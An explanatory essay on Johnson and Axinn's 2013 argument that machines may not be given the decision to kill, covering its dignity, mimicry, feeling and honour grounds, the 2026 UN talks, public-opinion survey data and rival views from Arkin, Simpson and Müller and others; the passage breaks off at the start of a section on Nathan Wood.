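# Johnson and Axinn's "The Morality of Autonomous Robots" and the case against letting machines decide to kill

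## The paper, its authors and the campaign for a ban

"The Morality of Autonomous Robots" is a 2013 article in the *Journal of Military Ethics* by the roboticist Aaron M. Johnson and the philosopher Sidney Axinn. They argue that people may not hand the decision to take a human life over to a machine, and they would forbid even a robot that picked out its targets more accurately than any soldier. Their reasons concern human dignity, the difference between being moral and imitating morality, the absence of feeling in a machine, and military honour.

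Johnson was still a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania when the article appeared. He received his PhD in 2014 and is now a professor of mechanical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, according to TUM's *Aaron Johnson*, a profile from the Technical University of Munich, where he was a visiting professor in 2025–26. He works on legged robots, and the publications listed on GRASP's *Aaron Johnson*, his page at Penn's robotics laboratory, include one on leaping with the help of a tail and another on a legged robot that explores several floors of a building semi-autonomously. Although he opposes lethal autonomy, he has accepted military funding, including a young investigator award from the Army Research Office, which funds basic science for the US Army.

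Axinn came to the subject through his work on Kant. He was an emeritus professor at Temple University, across the city from Penn, and had written a book on Kant's view of religion. In *A Moral Military* (1989), his best-known work on war, he asks whether a good soldier should ever disobey a direct order, whether there are limits on how to fight, whether military honour still affects the modern soldier, and whether human dignity is possible on a battlefield. He answers yes to each question. Axinn treats military honour, the standards of conduct by which soldiers tell legitimate fighting from dishonourable killing, as a concept of practical use, and his chapter on it discusses when an officer may lie to the enemy. The revised edition (2009) adds a chapter on torture and keeps a Kantian answer to the problem of "dirty hands", the claim that commanders must sometimes do wrong for a good end.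 Axinn had thus written about dignity and honour, two of the grounds on which the 2013 article rests, long before armed robots became a practical concern.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition follows one that the US Department of Defense issued in 2012. Other writers call such a weapon a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS), a lethal autonomous robot or, in campaign literature, a killer robot.

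Comparison with older weapons helps clarify what an autonomous weapon is. A landmine kills without anyone choosing the victim at that moment, but the mine doesn't select a victim either. Its fuse reacts to weight, whether the person stepping on it is a soldier or a child. A remotely piloted drone has no crew on board, but an operator on the ground chooses the target and decides to fire. Objections to drone strikes must therefore rest on something other than a machine choosing the victim.

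The third weapon, the Phalanx gun that warships carry against incoming missiles, is harder to classify. It finds and shoots at missiles by itself because sailors would react too late. A reference entry, *Warfare* (2026), sorts weapons by the human's position relative to the "loop" of decision. A pistol has a person in the loop, since it does nothing until someone pulls the trigger. A self-aiming rifle that times its own shot at a target a human has picked has a person on the loop. For the Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and an automatic sentry gun, the entry puts the human out of the loop. Someone can switch these weapons off, but nobody can watch and react at anything like their speed.

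In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow narrows the Pentagon's definition by adding a second condition, meant to exclude the Phalanx as merely automatic. He reserves the term for weapons complex enough that an observer may have to guess, case by case, at the "reasons" for what they do. His clearest example is a weapon whose behaviour comes from machine learning. The choice of definition matters to anyone drafting a treaty, because under the looser one navies have had autonomous weapons for decades and a ban would cover weapons they already own. It matters less for Johnson and Axinn, because a gun that fires only at missiles does not make the decision to kill that worries them, however it is classified.

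### Two rules of war and one idea from Kant

Much of the argument over these weapons concerns two rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Distinction requires fighters to tell combatants from civilians and forbids them to attack civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military gain. For example, a sniper on the roof of an apartment block is a lawful target, but whether an army may shell the block to kill the sniper depends on proportionality. Somebody has to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, and the two have no common unit.

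Kant held that things have a price, so something of equal value can replace them, while persons have dignity, an unconditional worth that has no equivalent. They have dignity because they can govern themselves by moral principles, so nobody may treat a person merely as an object or a tool. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* expresses the same idea as respect that moral agents owe one another.

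Under the rule of distinction, combatants are legitimate targets, so a machine that kills only combatants does not violate it. But a combatant is a person with as much dignity as anyone else. An objection based on dignity therefore applies whether the machine decides to kill a soldier or a civilian, and perfect target recognition would not answer it.

### The objections already on the table

Johnson and Axinn joined an argument that had been going on for several years. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) had in mind a US Army programme that aimed to have a "robot army" ready by 2012. He asked who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon takes part in an atrocity that would normally count as a war crime. He argued that the programmers cannot fairly be held responsible if the machine's autonomy leads it to act in ways they neither intended nor could foresee. The commander sent it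 out but did not choose its victims, and punishing the machine makes no sense if it cannot suffer. A war can be fought justly only if somebody is responsible for the deaths in it, so Sparrow concluded that sending such weapons to war is wrong. This problem is usually called the responsibility gap. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls it the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and credits Sparrow with developing it most fully.

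Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist, made a more practical argument in the *Journal of Military Ethics* in 2010. He doubted that robots could meet the requirements of distinction and proportionality, and he saw the record of drone strikes as a warning of how states would misuse automated ones. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, took a position closer to Johnson and Axinn's in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2012. He argued that the human rights to life and due process give states and individuals a duty not to delegate the authority to start using lethal force to a machine, and that a human being must judge whether each killing is legitimate.

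The debate spread beyond academic journals in 2012, when Human Rights Watch published a critical report on autonomous weapons. In 2013 a group of non-governmental organisations launched a campaign for a treaty to ban such weapons. *Robots and Respect* records that military and policy circles were by then speculating openly about using them extensively, an idea that the armed forces of the major industrial countries had earlier been quick to distance themselves from.

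Johnson and Axinn changed the order of the questions. They complained that people discussed what the sensors could do, where the robot sat in the chain of command and whose borders it crossed, without first asking whether to give away the decision to kill. Sharkey's doubts weaken with every improvement in machine vision, and the responsibility gap Sparrow identified might close if a legislature found a fair way to make some officer answerable. If Johnson and Axinn are right, neither development would make the weapon permissible. Their case is therefore more ambitious than the others, and they cannot rely on the failings of actual robots, which they would otherwise have to cite against the roboticist Ronald Arkin's attempt to design machines that obey the laws of war.

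### How far the demand for a ban has got

Chile appealed to dignity in a statement at the United Nations in 2015, and Costa Rica did so in 2016. These appeals show that governments objected to more than the risk of error. They are not evidence that either delegation had read Johnson and Axinn, since dignity is a standard term in human rights law.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. Halfway through its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the campaigners published a count of the governments that backed a binding treaty, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Because the convention's members decide by consensus, the remaining governments could block them. On 21 November, after five days of talks that ran into the early hours, the 128 parties agreed to "launch the elaboration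 of an international instrument" over the next two years. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, attributes those words to the conference president, Julien Thoni, who said some states had refused the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate".

The agreement leaves open whether the eventual rules will be binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes this to opposition from large arms producers, naming the United States, Russia and Israel. The campaign coalition, Stop Killer Robots, called the mandate "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch's deputy director for arms called it "disappointing". Even on the hopeful reading, the states have not set out to write a complete ban. Thoni told AFP that the process should work out which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which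 it can only regulate, so some autonomous weapons would probably stay legal. Johnson and Axinn oppose all weapons that decide to kill people, even regulated ones.

Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, told reporters that autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle", is already in use on the battlefield, according to The New Indian Express. A person may still decide whether to attack the targets that software helps to find, so it is unclear from her remark how much of the decision to kill machines now make.

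### What the public thinks

Public opinion seems at first to strongly support Johnson and Axinn's conclusion. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) report a preregistered online survey of 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, which the polling company Ipsos conducted between late January and early March 2026. To measure what they call principled opposition to lethal autonomy, they asked respondents how far they agreed that no machine should decide who lives or dies unless a human is in control, that autonomous weapons breach basic ethical standards, and that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally wrong. The survey also described six military uses of AI and asked how appropriate each was. Respondents gave all answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

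The table gives the average agreement with the first statement, next to the average ratings of two of the lethal uses.

| Country | Machines should never decide life and death without human control | Appropriate: AI suggests attack options during combat | Appropriate: AI defence system destroys enemy units with no human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
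| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| France | 6.12 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| China | 5.49 | 5.40 | 4.98 |

Agreement with the principle is high in every country, and the fully autonomous system is the least popular of the six uses in each. But its average rating falls below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, which is a mistake because the scale starts at 1. Many people must have agreed that machines should never decide life and death and then rated a machine that does so as fairly appropriate.

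The wording may be part of the explanation. The item describes a defence system and "enemy units", which could bring to mind tanks or incoming drones more readily than people, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more principled resistance. But principled opposition also seems to have little influence on how people judge a concrete case. Other things equal, respondents one standard deviation more opposed in principle rated the autonomous system about 0.17 points lower, while those whose belief that AI benefits society was one standard deviation stronger rated it 0.74 points higher. Across all six uses combined, principled opposition made no detectable difference.

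The averages probably overstate acceptance of the weapons somewhat, because people with stronger principled objections were more likely to leave all six uses unrated. In France 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six, compared with 6.6% in China. The survey did not cover Ukraine, Russia or Israel.

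## Johnson and Axinn's reasons against letting machines decide to kill

Johnson and Axinn give four reasons against letting machines decide to kill. They intend each reason to hold even if the machine makes no mistakes.

Suppose an enemy rifleman in uniform leaves a trench and moves towards a bridge where engineers are working. He isn't wounded, he hasn't tried to surrender, and there are no civilians nearby. A soldier on the ridge above fires once and kills him. Now suppose that a robot in her place, with exactly the same information, fires at the same instant and hits the same spot, so that the two are equally accurate. Either way the rifleman is dead, the engineers are safe, and the shot complies with distinction and proportionality. Anyone who condemns the robot's shot but accepts the soldier's must therefore base the distinction on something other than the result.

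The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, sorts objections to autonomous weapons into those about what the machines can do, those about what people ought to let them do, and those about how they would affect the likelihood of war. Johnson and Axinn's reasons are all about what people ought to let machines do, so the bridge case is a fair test of them.

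### Treating a person as an object

Johnson and Axinn write that giving a programmed machine the ability to "decide" to kill a human being is "to abandon the concept of human dignity". Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, quotes the passage in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a critical post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Johnson and Axinn start from Kant's premise that nobody may treat a rational being merely as an object. They infer that people who program a machine to kill a rational being are treating that being merely as an object.

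Johnson and Axinn put "decide" in quotation marks, and the word "autonomous" needs similar care. For Kant, autonomy is moral self-government, which, as Pop stresses in an ICRC post, is more than the freedom to make one's own choices. A weapon is autonomous only in the engineering sense that it runs without an operator. So the robot that kills the rifleman at the bridge lacks the kind of autonomy that gives him dignity.

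On this account, the people who give the machine its power commit the wrong. Johnson and Axinn therefore don't need to show that the robot, which cannot insult anyone, holds the rifleman in contempt. The soldier on the ridge looked at this man and judged that she was permitted to kill him. The people responsible for the robot decided earlier that it would kill whoever met certain conditions, and none of them had this man in mind. According to Sharkey, Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, later argued that a person targeted by an autonomous weapon becomes an object for destruction and has no chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity.

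Johnson and Axinn concede that machines sometimes kill people by accident. When a robot arm in a car factory crushes a worker, the factory owner may have been careless, but nobody wanted the death, and the people who installed the arm will count it as a failure. When a military robot kills a rifleman, it has worked properly, because the army made killing people one of the robot's functions.

That contrast explains why a lethal machine is worse than a dangerous one, but not why the robot is worse than the soldier, who also killed on purpose and with a rifle built for killing. To distinguish the robot from the soldier, Johnson and Axinn have to rely on the fact that people hand the decision over to the robot, whereas the soldier's rifle did nothing until she had judged that she was permitted to shoot.

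If the decision to kill is what matters, a remotely piloted drone falls into the same moral category as a soldier, because its operator chooses to fire. Johnson and Axinn do treat lethal autonomy as raising issues beyond those of remotely operated drones. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, describes a concern among other critics that the drones of the United States and other countries were precursors of more autonomous weapons. But someone could share this concern about where drones will lead and still accept that a drone operator's decision respects the target's dignity.

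The argument also doesn't apply to a ship's gun that fires only at missiles. If the gun mistook an airliner for a missile, the deaths would be like the one in the factory. The argument would apply if its operators set it to shoot down crewed aircraft, because killing pilots would then be part of its function.

Mines are a harder case. A mine decides nothing, so an objection to handing over the decision doesn't apply to it. Yet anyone who lays an anti-personnel mine sets a device to kill whoever comes along, which seems as clear a case as any of treating people as objects. Someone who accepts the dignity argument must either condemn mines along with robots or hold that delegating the decision is a further wrong, which the mine-layer doesn't commit.

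Whatever the answer about mines, the argument covers every machine programmed to kill people, however accurate, and nothing in its premise limits it to war. Heyns objected on the same ground to uncrewed systems that use force in law enforcement, calling them an "affront to human dignity", as Pop notes in the ICRC post.

### Acting morally and being moral

The robot's designers might try to meet the objection by programming it with the laws of war, or training it on the choices of conscientious soldiers, until it holds its fire whenever a good soldier would. Johnson and Axinn would reply that the robot is mimicking morality. Sharkey summarises their view as being that a machine cannot be moral and can only follow its programmers' values.

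Johnson and Axinn (2014) developed this point the next year in *Acting vs. being moral*, a four-page paper for an engineering ethics symposium in Chicago. They allow that a robot may do things that would count as moral if a human being did them, either by mimicking its creators or by following their instructions. They argue that neither makes the robot moral, because the answer to a moral question is less important than the process by which someone arrives at it. No one can therefore fully judge morality with a behavioural test. Even if a machine and a panel of admirable people gave the same answers to a hundred dilemmas, the test would have compared only their answers.

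As evidence, they point out that ethicists answer many moral questions differently, depending on what Johnson and Axinn call an individual's "moral style". In the case of the sniper on the roof of an apartment block, one ethicist counts the lives at stake and says the army may shell the building, while another says that nobody may knowingly kill the residents. Both have thought hard and in good faith, and few people would call either of them immoral. If being moral meant giving the correct answer, at least one of them would not be moral.

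The disagreement shows that someone can be moral and mistaken, but by itself it doesn't show that a machine could never reach its answers in the right way. To show that, Johnson and Axinn need their other premise, that a machine can rely only on its programmers' values. If asked why they fired, the soldier and the robot could both report that the target was an armed enemy heading for the bridge. But the soldier would be giving a reason that she had accepted and might have rejected, while the robot would be listing the conditions under which its program makes it fire.

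A more familiar argument about judgement sounds similar but depends on the machine making mistakes. Asaro holds that the laws of war, unlike the rules of chess, require interpretation. Sharkey illustrates the point with the Red Cross guidelines on when a civilian becomes a lawful target. The civilian's actions must directly cause at least a threshold level of harm to military operations, and the civilian must intend them to help one side at the other's expense. It is hard to turn such guidelines into unambiguous rules for a computer, and a robot might well apply them badly, but Johnson and Axinn's argument would hold even if the robot applied them perfectly.

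The widest of Johnson and Axinn's four reasons is that some decisions are "so innately moral" that people cannot delegate them to a machine. The robot in the 2014 paper may be a physical or a digital being, so this reason also applies to software with no body and no weapon. Their central case is the decision to kill a person. Deciding when to turn the heating on, which Sharkey gives as a trivial example of what people leave to computers, is presumably not innately moral. Many decisions between these two are open to dispute. A judge's decision to imprison someone looks like a plausible candidate, and anyone who accepts the argument about weapons will need some way to tell which other decisions are innately moral.

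### Feeling the seriousness of killing

Johnson and Axinn say that a machine run by a program has no human emotions, and so no feelings about the seriousness of killing a human being. They assume that killing is so serious that whoever decides to do it should be able to feel that seriousness. Since a robot can't, they conclude that nobody should let it decide.

Feeling could matter because it changes what soldiers do. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012, according to Sharkey's summary, that taking humans out of the process would remove an opportunity for compassion, which can reduce civilian deaths. This is a good reason to want a human at a checkpoint, where a nervous driver may fail to stop, but it doesn't apply at the bridge, where the soldier fires regardless of what she feels.

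The robot's lack of feeling can count against it there only if that lack matters in itself. Bonnie Docherty comes closer to this argument in a later Human Rights Watch report. According to Sharkey, she objects that a lifeless device has no real respect for human life and cannot "comprehend the significance of its loss". In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins also point to a machine's inability to understand the value of human life. They observe that many people find the idea of being killed by such a weapon grotesque, but that critics have struggled to explain why it makes a significant moral difference whether a machine or a human combatant does the killing.

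Comprehending is different from feeling, however. A surgeon may fully understand what a patient's death means and feel very little during the operation. If Johnson and Axinn are asking for comprehension, their complaint about feeling is close to their complaint about mimicry, which is that the machine imitates a decision without understanding what is at stake. If they are asking for emotion, the complaint is a separate one, but it also applies to some people, such as a soldier who has stopped feeling anything after a long war. The most defensible version is probably that a person who decides to kill must be capable of feeling how serious it is, even if she does not feel it at the time.

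It is also the narrowest of the four reasons, because it rules out only machines without feelings. Building a machine that felt the weight of killing would answer it.

### What military honour adds

Johnson and Axinn also say that using a lethal autonomous robot would violate military honour. On this view, the officers and soldiers who use the robot are at fault, regardless of how it works internally.

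Axinn had worked out his idea of honour in *A Moral Military*, a philosophical study of the Hague and Geneva Conventions, which contain much of the written law of war. He interprets "war crime" strictly and doesn't count any war crime as honourable, so a soldier could not plead honour as an excuse for one. He also warns soldiers and informed civilians not to "lose their moral nerve" or give up honour "to satisfy immoral political requests".

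Axinn's belief that human dignity is possible on a battlefield also supports the argument about objects. If enemy soldiers lost their dignity once the fighting began, a robot could not violate it. Axinn thinks soldiers can kill one another and still respect one another as persons by following a code of honour.

It is less obvious how the robot breaks that code, since its shot at the bridge is not a war crime. If honour required only that soldiers commit no war crimes, an army could honourably send out a robot that obeyed the law. Honour must therefore require something of the one who shoots besides a lawful result, and two parts of Axinn's book suggest what that might be.

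Axinn thinks a good soldier should sometimes disobey a direct order. A soldier who obeys an order to fire could have refused, so her obedience is her own act. Designers might program a robot to reject certain orders, but Johnson and Axinn would say that the refusal was the designers' act. Axinn also asks "Why Sacrifice Myself?" in the title of his chapter on morality. Honour often requires soldiers to sacrifice something. A patrol that takes a prisoner when it would be safer to shoot him accepts danger for the sake of a rule. A robot sacrifices nothing by holding its fire, because it has no life to risk.

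Both suggestions fill in Johnson and Axinn's claim, but the one about sacrifice implies that drone operators and artillery crews far behind the lines also act dishonourably, because they don't share the danger. Some critics of autonomous weapons lean towards that conclusion. Ulgen, whom Sharkey cites, argues on Kantian grounds that these weapons deny the equality of persons, because their users escape physical risk while their targets face more of it. Johnson and Axinn want an objection that goes beyond those against remotely operated drones, so the soldier's ability to refuse supports their case better than her exposure to danger.

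The argument about military honour applies only to armed forces, because the code binds soldiers. The arguments about dignity, mimicry and feeling would also apply to a police department that bought the same robot.

### From four reasons to a ban

A critic could refute one of these arguments without refuting them all. If a machine really felt horror at killing, the argument from feeling would no longer apply to it, but the argument from mimicry still would, because the machine might have strong emotions and still have only the values its makers gave it.

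Suppose the machine also arrives at its own moral principles and governs itself by them. It would no longer be mimicking, so the mimicry argument would not apply. The dignity argument would not apply either, since Johnson and Axinn aim it at a "programmed machine", and posting this one on the ridge would be much like posting another soldier. The honour argument would weaken as well, because the machine could presumably refuse orders. Kant ascribed dignity to every rational nature, so commanders would also have to ask whether they may treat such a being as equipment. The three arguments locate the wrong in different places, but they all assume that the robot is not a moral agent.

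Johnson and Axinn would not accept that such a machine is possible. They write that people cannot delegate some moral decisions to a machine "no matter how advanced it appears". Their position is very hard to refute because, in their view, no performance on a test range could prove that a machine had become moral. But a soldier's conduct doesn't prove that she is moral either, so Johnson and Axinn must credit her with the capacity on some other ground, most likely that she is a human being like those who judge her.

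Johnson and Axinn want to ban the use of autonomous robots in lethal operations. An army could still send a robot to carry supplies or to explore a building, as one of Johnson's own robots does. Others ask for regulation, but they ask for a ban because of cases like the bridge. Regulators try to separate acceptable uses of a weapon from unacceptable ones. If the robot's shot is wrong even when it is lawful, accurate and harmless to civilians, regulators have no acceptable lethal use to permit.

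This step works only if nothing can outweigh the wrong. Suppose that sending robots would save a thousand civilians. If the wrong is merely pro tanto, meaning that it counts against an act but can be outweighed, saving those lives might justify sending the robots. Kantian dignity is supposed to rule out such trade-offs because it has a worth that nothing else can replace. Axinn's view of honour rules them out too, since he refuses to let commanders do wrong for a good end. The robot's lack of feeling does not rule them out, because a general could regret it and still send the robot to save the civilians. The demand for an absolute ban therefore rests mainly on dignity, on honour, and on the claim that some decisions cannot be delegated at all.

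In their 2014 paper, Johnson and Axinn distinguish what it might be illegal for a machine to do, which depends on the laws of the current political leadership, from the decisions that people morally may not delegate to it. A treaty would write into law a prohibition that they think already holds, so in their view an army whose government never signed the treaty would still be wrong to let a robot decide to kill.

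## The case for allowing machines to decide

At the bridge, the robot and the soldier shoot equally well, so no life depends on which of them the army sends, but elsewhere a life might. Suppose the soldier is alone at a checkpoint at dusk, a week after a bomb killed her friend, and a car fails to slow down. If she waits and the car holds a bomb, she dies, so she fires, and kills a family whose brakes had failed. A robot could have let the car come closer, because the army would have lost only a machine if the car had held a bomb. If robots would spare enough families like this one, forbidding them means that more innocent people die, and anyone who supports a ban has to justify those deaths.

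### Arkin's argument

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin begins by observing that soldiers have always committed atrocities and that some 150 years of humanitarian law have not stopped them. The causes he lists include revenge for heavy losses, unclear orders, inexperienced troops, pressure for a high body count and pleasure in the power to kill. He blames the conditions more than the soldiers, since he thinks nobody could function well under the strain of modern war.

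Arkin then argues that a machine could lack the weaknesses behind many of these crimes. It does not need to protect itself, so it can wait to fire until it is more certain of its target. Its designers can leave out anger and fear, and can avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. This tendency may explain why the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin expects robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information from many sources faster. Robots working beside soldiers could also record crimes, and their presence alone might deter some.

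Arkin wants designers to build the laws of war into the robot and confine it to narrow, highly specific situations, where it would not need a human's full moral faculties. The philosopher Vincent Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, explains how this could work for proportionality. A commander allows the Phalanx gun to fire freely only when any fast, missile-like object is almost certainly hostile. A commander could likewise send an armed drone to a stretch of ocean that only the enemy's navy is likely to occupy. The drone would choose which ships to attack, but the commander would already have weighed the danger to civilians.

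Arkin concludes that if such machines broke the laws of war less often than soldiers do, they would save civilians, and armies might have a duty to use them. He notes that Human Rights Watch once took a similar view of precision-guided munitions in cities, and he finds its call for a ban on autonomous weapons hard to reconcile with that earlier view.

He had tested only a prototype, in simulation, and he expected robots to outperform soldiers "but not soon and not easily". He supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, but considers an outright ban premature. He agrees with Johnson and Axinn that the robot would not be a moral agent, but he doesn't think it has to be one, because a civilian it spares survives whether or not it understands why it should spare her.

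Arkin's point about self-protection does not by itself justify letting machines decide. A remotely operated machine at the checkpoint could also let the car come closer, because its operator would be miles away, and a person would still decide whether to fire. The case for letting the machine decide must therefore rest on the faults that remote operators still have, such as anger, bias and slowness. Arkin does point out that drone crews have wrongly killed civilians.

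### What troops in Iraq told the army

Arkin cites a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office as evidence that many soldiers cannot strictly follow the laws of war. Harben (2007) reports in an army news release, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, that the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq between August and October 2006. The survey mainly covered their mental health but was the first in its series to ask about battlefield ethics.

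Some of the results in the table come from the survey, as cited by the philosopher Nathan Wood in *The Problem with Killer Robots*. The others come from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* and from the campaign group Human Rights First.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| All non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
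| All non-combatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Torture should be allowed if it would save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |
| Had harmed a non-combatant when it was not necessary | 4% | 7% |

About a tenth of the troops said they had mistreated non-combatants, which included hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. According to Harben, soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. The same was true of soldiers who had seen heavy combat or who screened positive for a mental health problem.

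Major General Gale Pollock, the army's acting surgeon general, told reporters that anger was a normal reaction to seeing friends killed and that the troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them. Sergeant Sara Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, quotes her remarks alongside the finding that a tenth reported mistreatment, which is hard to reconcile with Pollock's claim that the troops had not acted on their thoughts. But it is also easy to read too much into the answers about attitudes. Most of the 53% of soldiers who did not agree that all non-combatants deserve dignity and respect also did not agree that all of them should be treated as insurgents.

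The survey supports Arkin's premise that troops sometimes behave badly and that anger tends to accompany it. But it does not compare troops with robots, and a machine that never gets angry can still mistake a camera tripod for a weapon. The troops reported hitting, kicking and damaging property, which does not show how often soldiers wrongly kill, the rate a robot would have to improve on. The troops were also fighting insurgents who lived among civilians, whereas Arkin has wars between states in mind and says that robots for counterinsurgency are not a short-term goal.

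An army that learns that angry troops mistreat civilians can also try to reduce their anger. The survey team recommended ethics training, along with either shorter deployments or longer breaks between them. Arkin would reply that war crimes have persisted through many improvements in training. That is a reason to try another approach as well, but it does not show that the other approach will work.

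### How much risk may a regulator tolerate?

Arkin defends autonomous weapons solely on the ground that they would reduce the total number of civilian deaths. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend the same weapons without relying on totals. They work within just war theory, the tradition about when and how people may fight, which does not let an army sacrifice one innocent person merely because others gain more.

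Simpson and Müller begin with the example of bridges. No engineer builds a bridge to survive every possible flood. A regulator decides what load, temperature and earthquake it must withstand, and they call this required reliability the tolerance level. If the bridge falls, the engineer is to blame if he put too much sand in the concrete, and a driver is to blame if he caused the collapse by taking a seven-ton truck over a bridge marked for five. But nobody is to blame if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge.

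For a robot, the regulator would specify how reliably it must attack only combatants. Engineers would be accountable for building it to that standard, and commanders for using it only in the conditions for which it was licensed. Some civilian deaths might still occur for which nobody was to blame. Simpson and Müller imagine a robot that attacks one non-combatant for every hundred combatants, and argue that using it could still be permissible.

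This is also their answer to Sparrow's responsibility gap. They compare the robot to a child soldier, who may be too young to be fully responsible for a killing. The blame then falls on the commanders who armed the child, and in the same way those who send out an unreliable robot are responsible for what it does. Müller adds that a robot's stored records would make it easier to establish who ordered what, which is often impossible after a battle.

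The tolerance level cannot be whatever a government finds convenient. Simpson and Müller use an example from the philosopher James Lenman to show why a lower death toll is not enough. In the example, each person in a population of 20 million has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. Lenman compares policies E and F, and Simpson and Müller add G and H.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
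|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

F saves more lives than E, but it does so by making a million people five times as likely to die as before. G is also unequal, but it lowers everyone's risk. H would be fairer than G, but no army can achieve it with robots, because they remove the danger to its own soldiers while leaving some danger to the enemy's civilians. Simpson and Müller think sending robots can resemble G.

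Simpson and Müller require that a civilian's risk of unjust death be lower from a force that includes robots than from an all-human force, and as low as is technologically feasible. On their view, an army may not accept a higher risk to civilians to protect its own soldiers. Their reasoning also seems to rule out relying on the average risk across civilians. If robots made most civilians safer but often mistook farmers carrying long tools for riflemen, the farmers would be in the position of the unlucky million under F.

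Their best examples are places with few civilians, such as the air, the deep sea and nearly uninhabited land. In 2015 they thought it feasible that within a decade robots would distinguish tanks and artillery from ordinary vehicles by heat and shape. Sparrow, though an opponent, concedes in *Robots and Respect* that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually admitted. Recognising individual people as combatants is much harder, and Müller expected it to remain so for some time.

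Simpson and Müller call whether r2 would be lower in a real war a "deep and difficult question". Arkin thinks it probably would be, and Noel Sharkey thinks the opposite. There is no measured rate in Arkin's simulation, Simpson and Müller's one-in-a-hundred example, or the campaigner Nicole van Rooijen's remark that the technology is already in use. Where a person approves the targets that software suggests, the rate of mistakes depends on both, so it would not show how accurately the software would choose alone. A fair test would compare wrongful deaths caused by robots, by soldiers and by remote operators in similar fighting.

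Even a favourable result would not account for the wars that robots might encourage. If robots halved the civilian deaths in each war but doubled the number of wars, just as many civilians would die. Müller accepts that the weapons would make war more likely in the short run, but sees no reason to expect this in the long run, once both sides have them. He qualifies his claim with "probably" in his title, and he rejects a ban but asks for binding technical standards. He also considers it an advantage that robots follow orders more closely than soldiers do, but this helps civilians only when the orders are lawful.

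### Robots as deputies

MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues that handing over the decision is nothing new. Legislators make laws that judges and police apply, and generals give orders that soldiers carry out. In each case someone deputises an agent they don't then directly control. We expect a police officer to do one job about as well as fallible people do it, not to master the whole of morality. MacIntosh thinks a robot should face the same test and could be a better deputy because it would not be biased, tired or vengeful.

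His example is a government that wants to help one side in a civil war but fears that its allies would use any weapons it sent them for revenge. The government might do better to send autonomous weapons it had programmed itself. He admits that machines find it harder to recognise things in the world than to apply rules. He suggests that a machine general, which could ask officers about risks and targets, might be easier to build than a machine soldier.

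The comparison works well for routine tasks such as checking tax returns, which computers already do. Applied to killing, it assumes that a machine can stand in for a moral agent, which Johnson and Axinn deny. MacIntosh himself says that understanding the law includes knowing when to break it, and that people should let a device choose its own behaviour only when it can do "the right things for the right reasons", at least in the situations it is meant for. He doubts that anything could be a full moral agent without caring about its ends. By those standards, an unfeeling weapon may not qualify as a deputy, however impartial it is.

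In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA, Erich Riesen argues that states should not expose their soldiers to unnecessary danger, including psychological harm and guilt. A robot that obeyed the laws of war only as well as drones do would therefore still be preferable, because fewer young people would have to kill. Johnson and Axinn consider the capacity to feel the burden of killing a reason to leave the decision with people.

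### Why would such a good robot need to kill?

Nathan Wood grants the defenders nearly all their claims for the sake of argument. He argues that if robots could aim better than any soldier, think faster, never panic and move closer at little moral risk, armies would have no good reason to let them kill.

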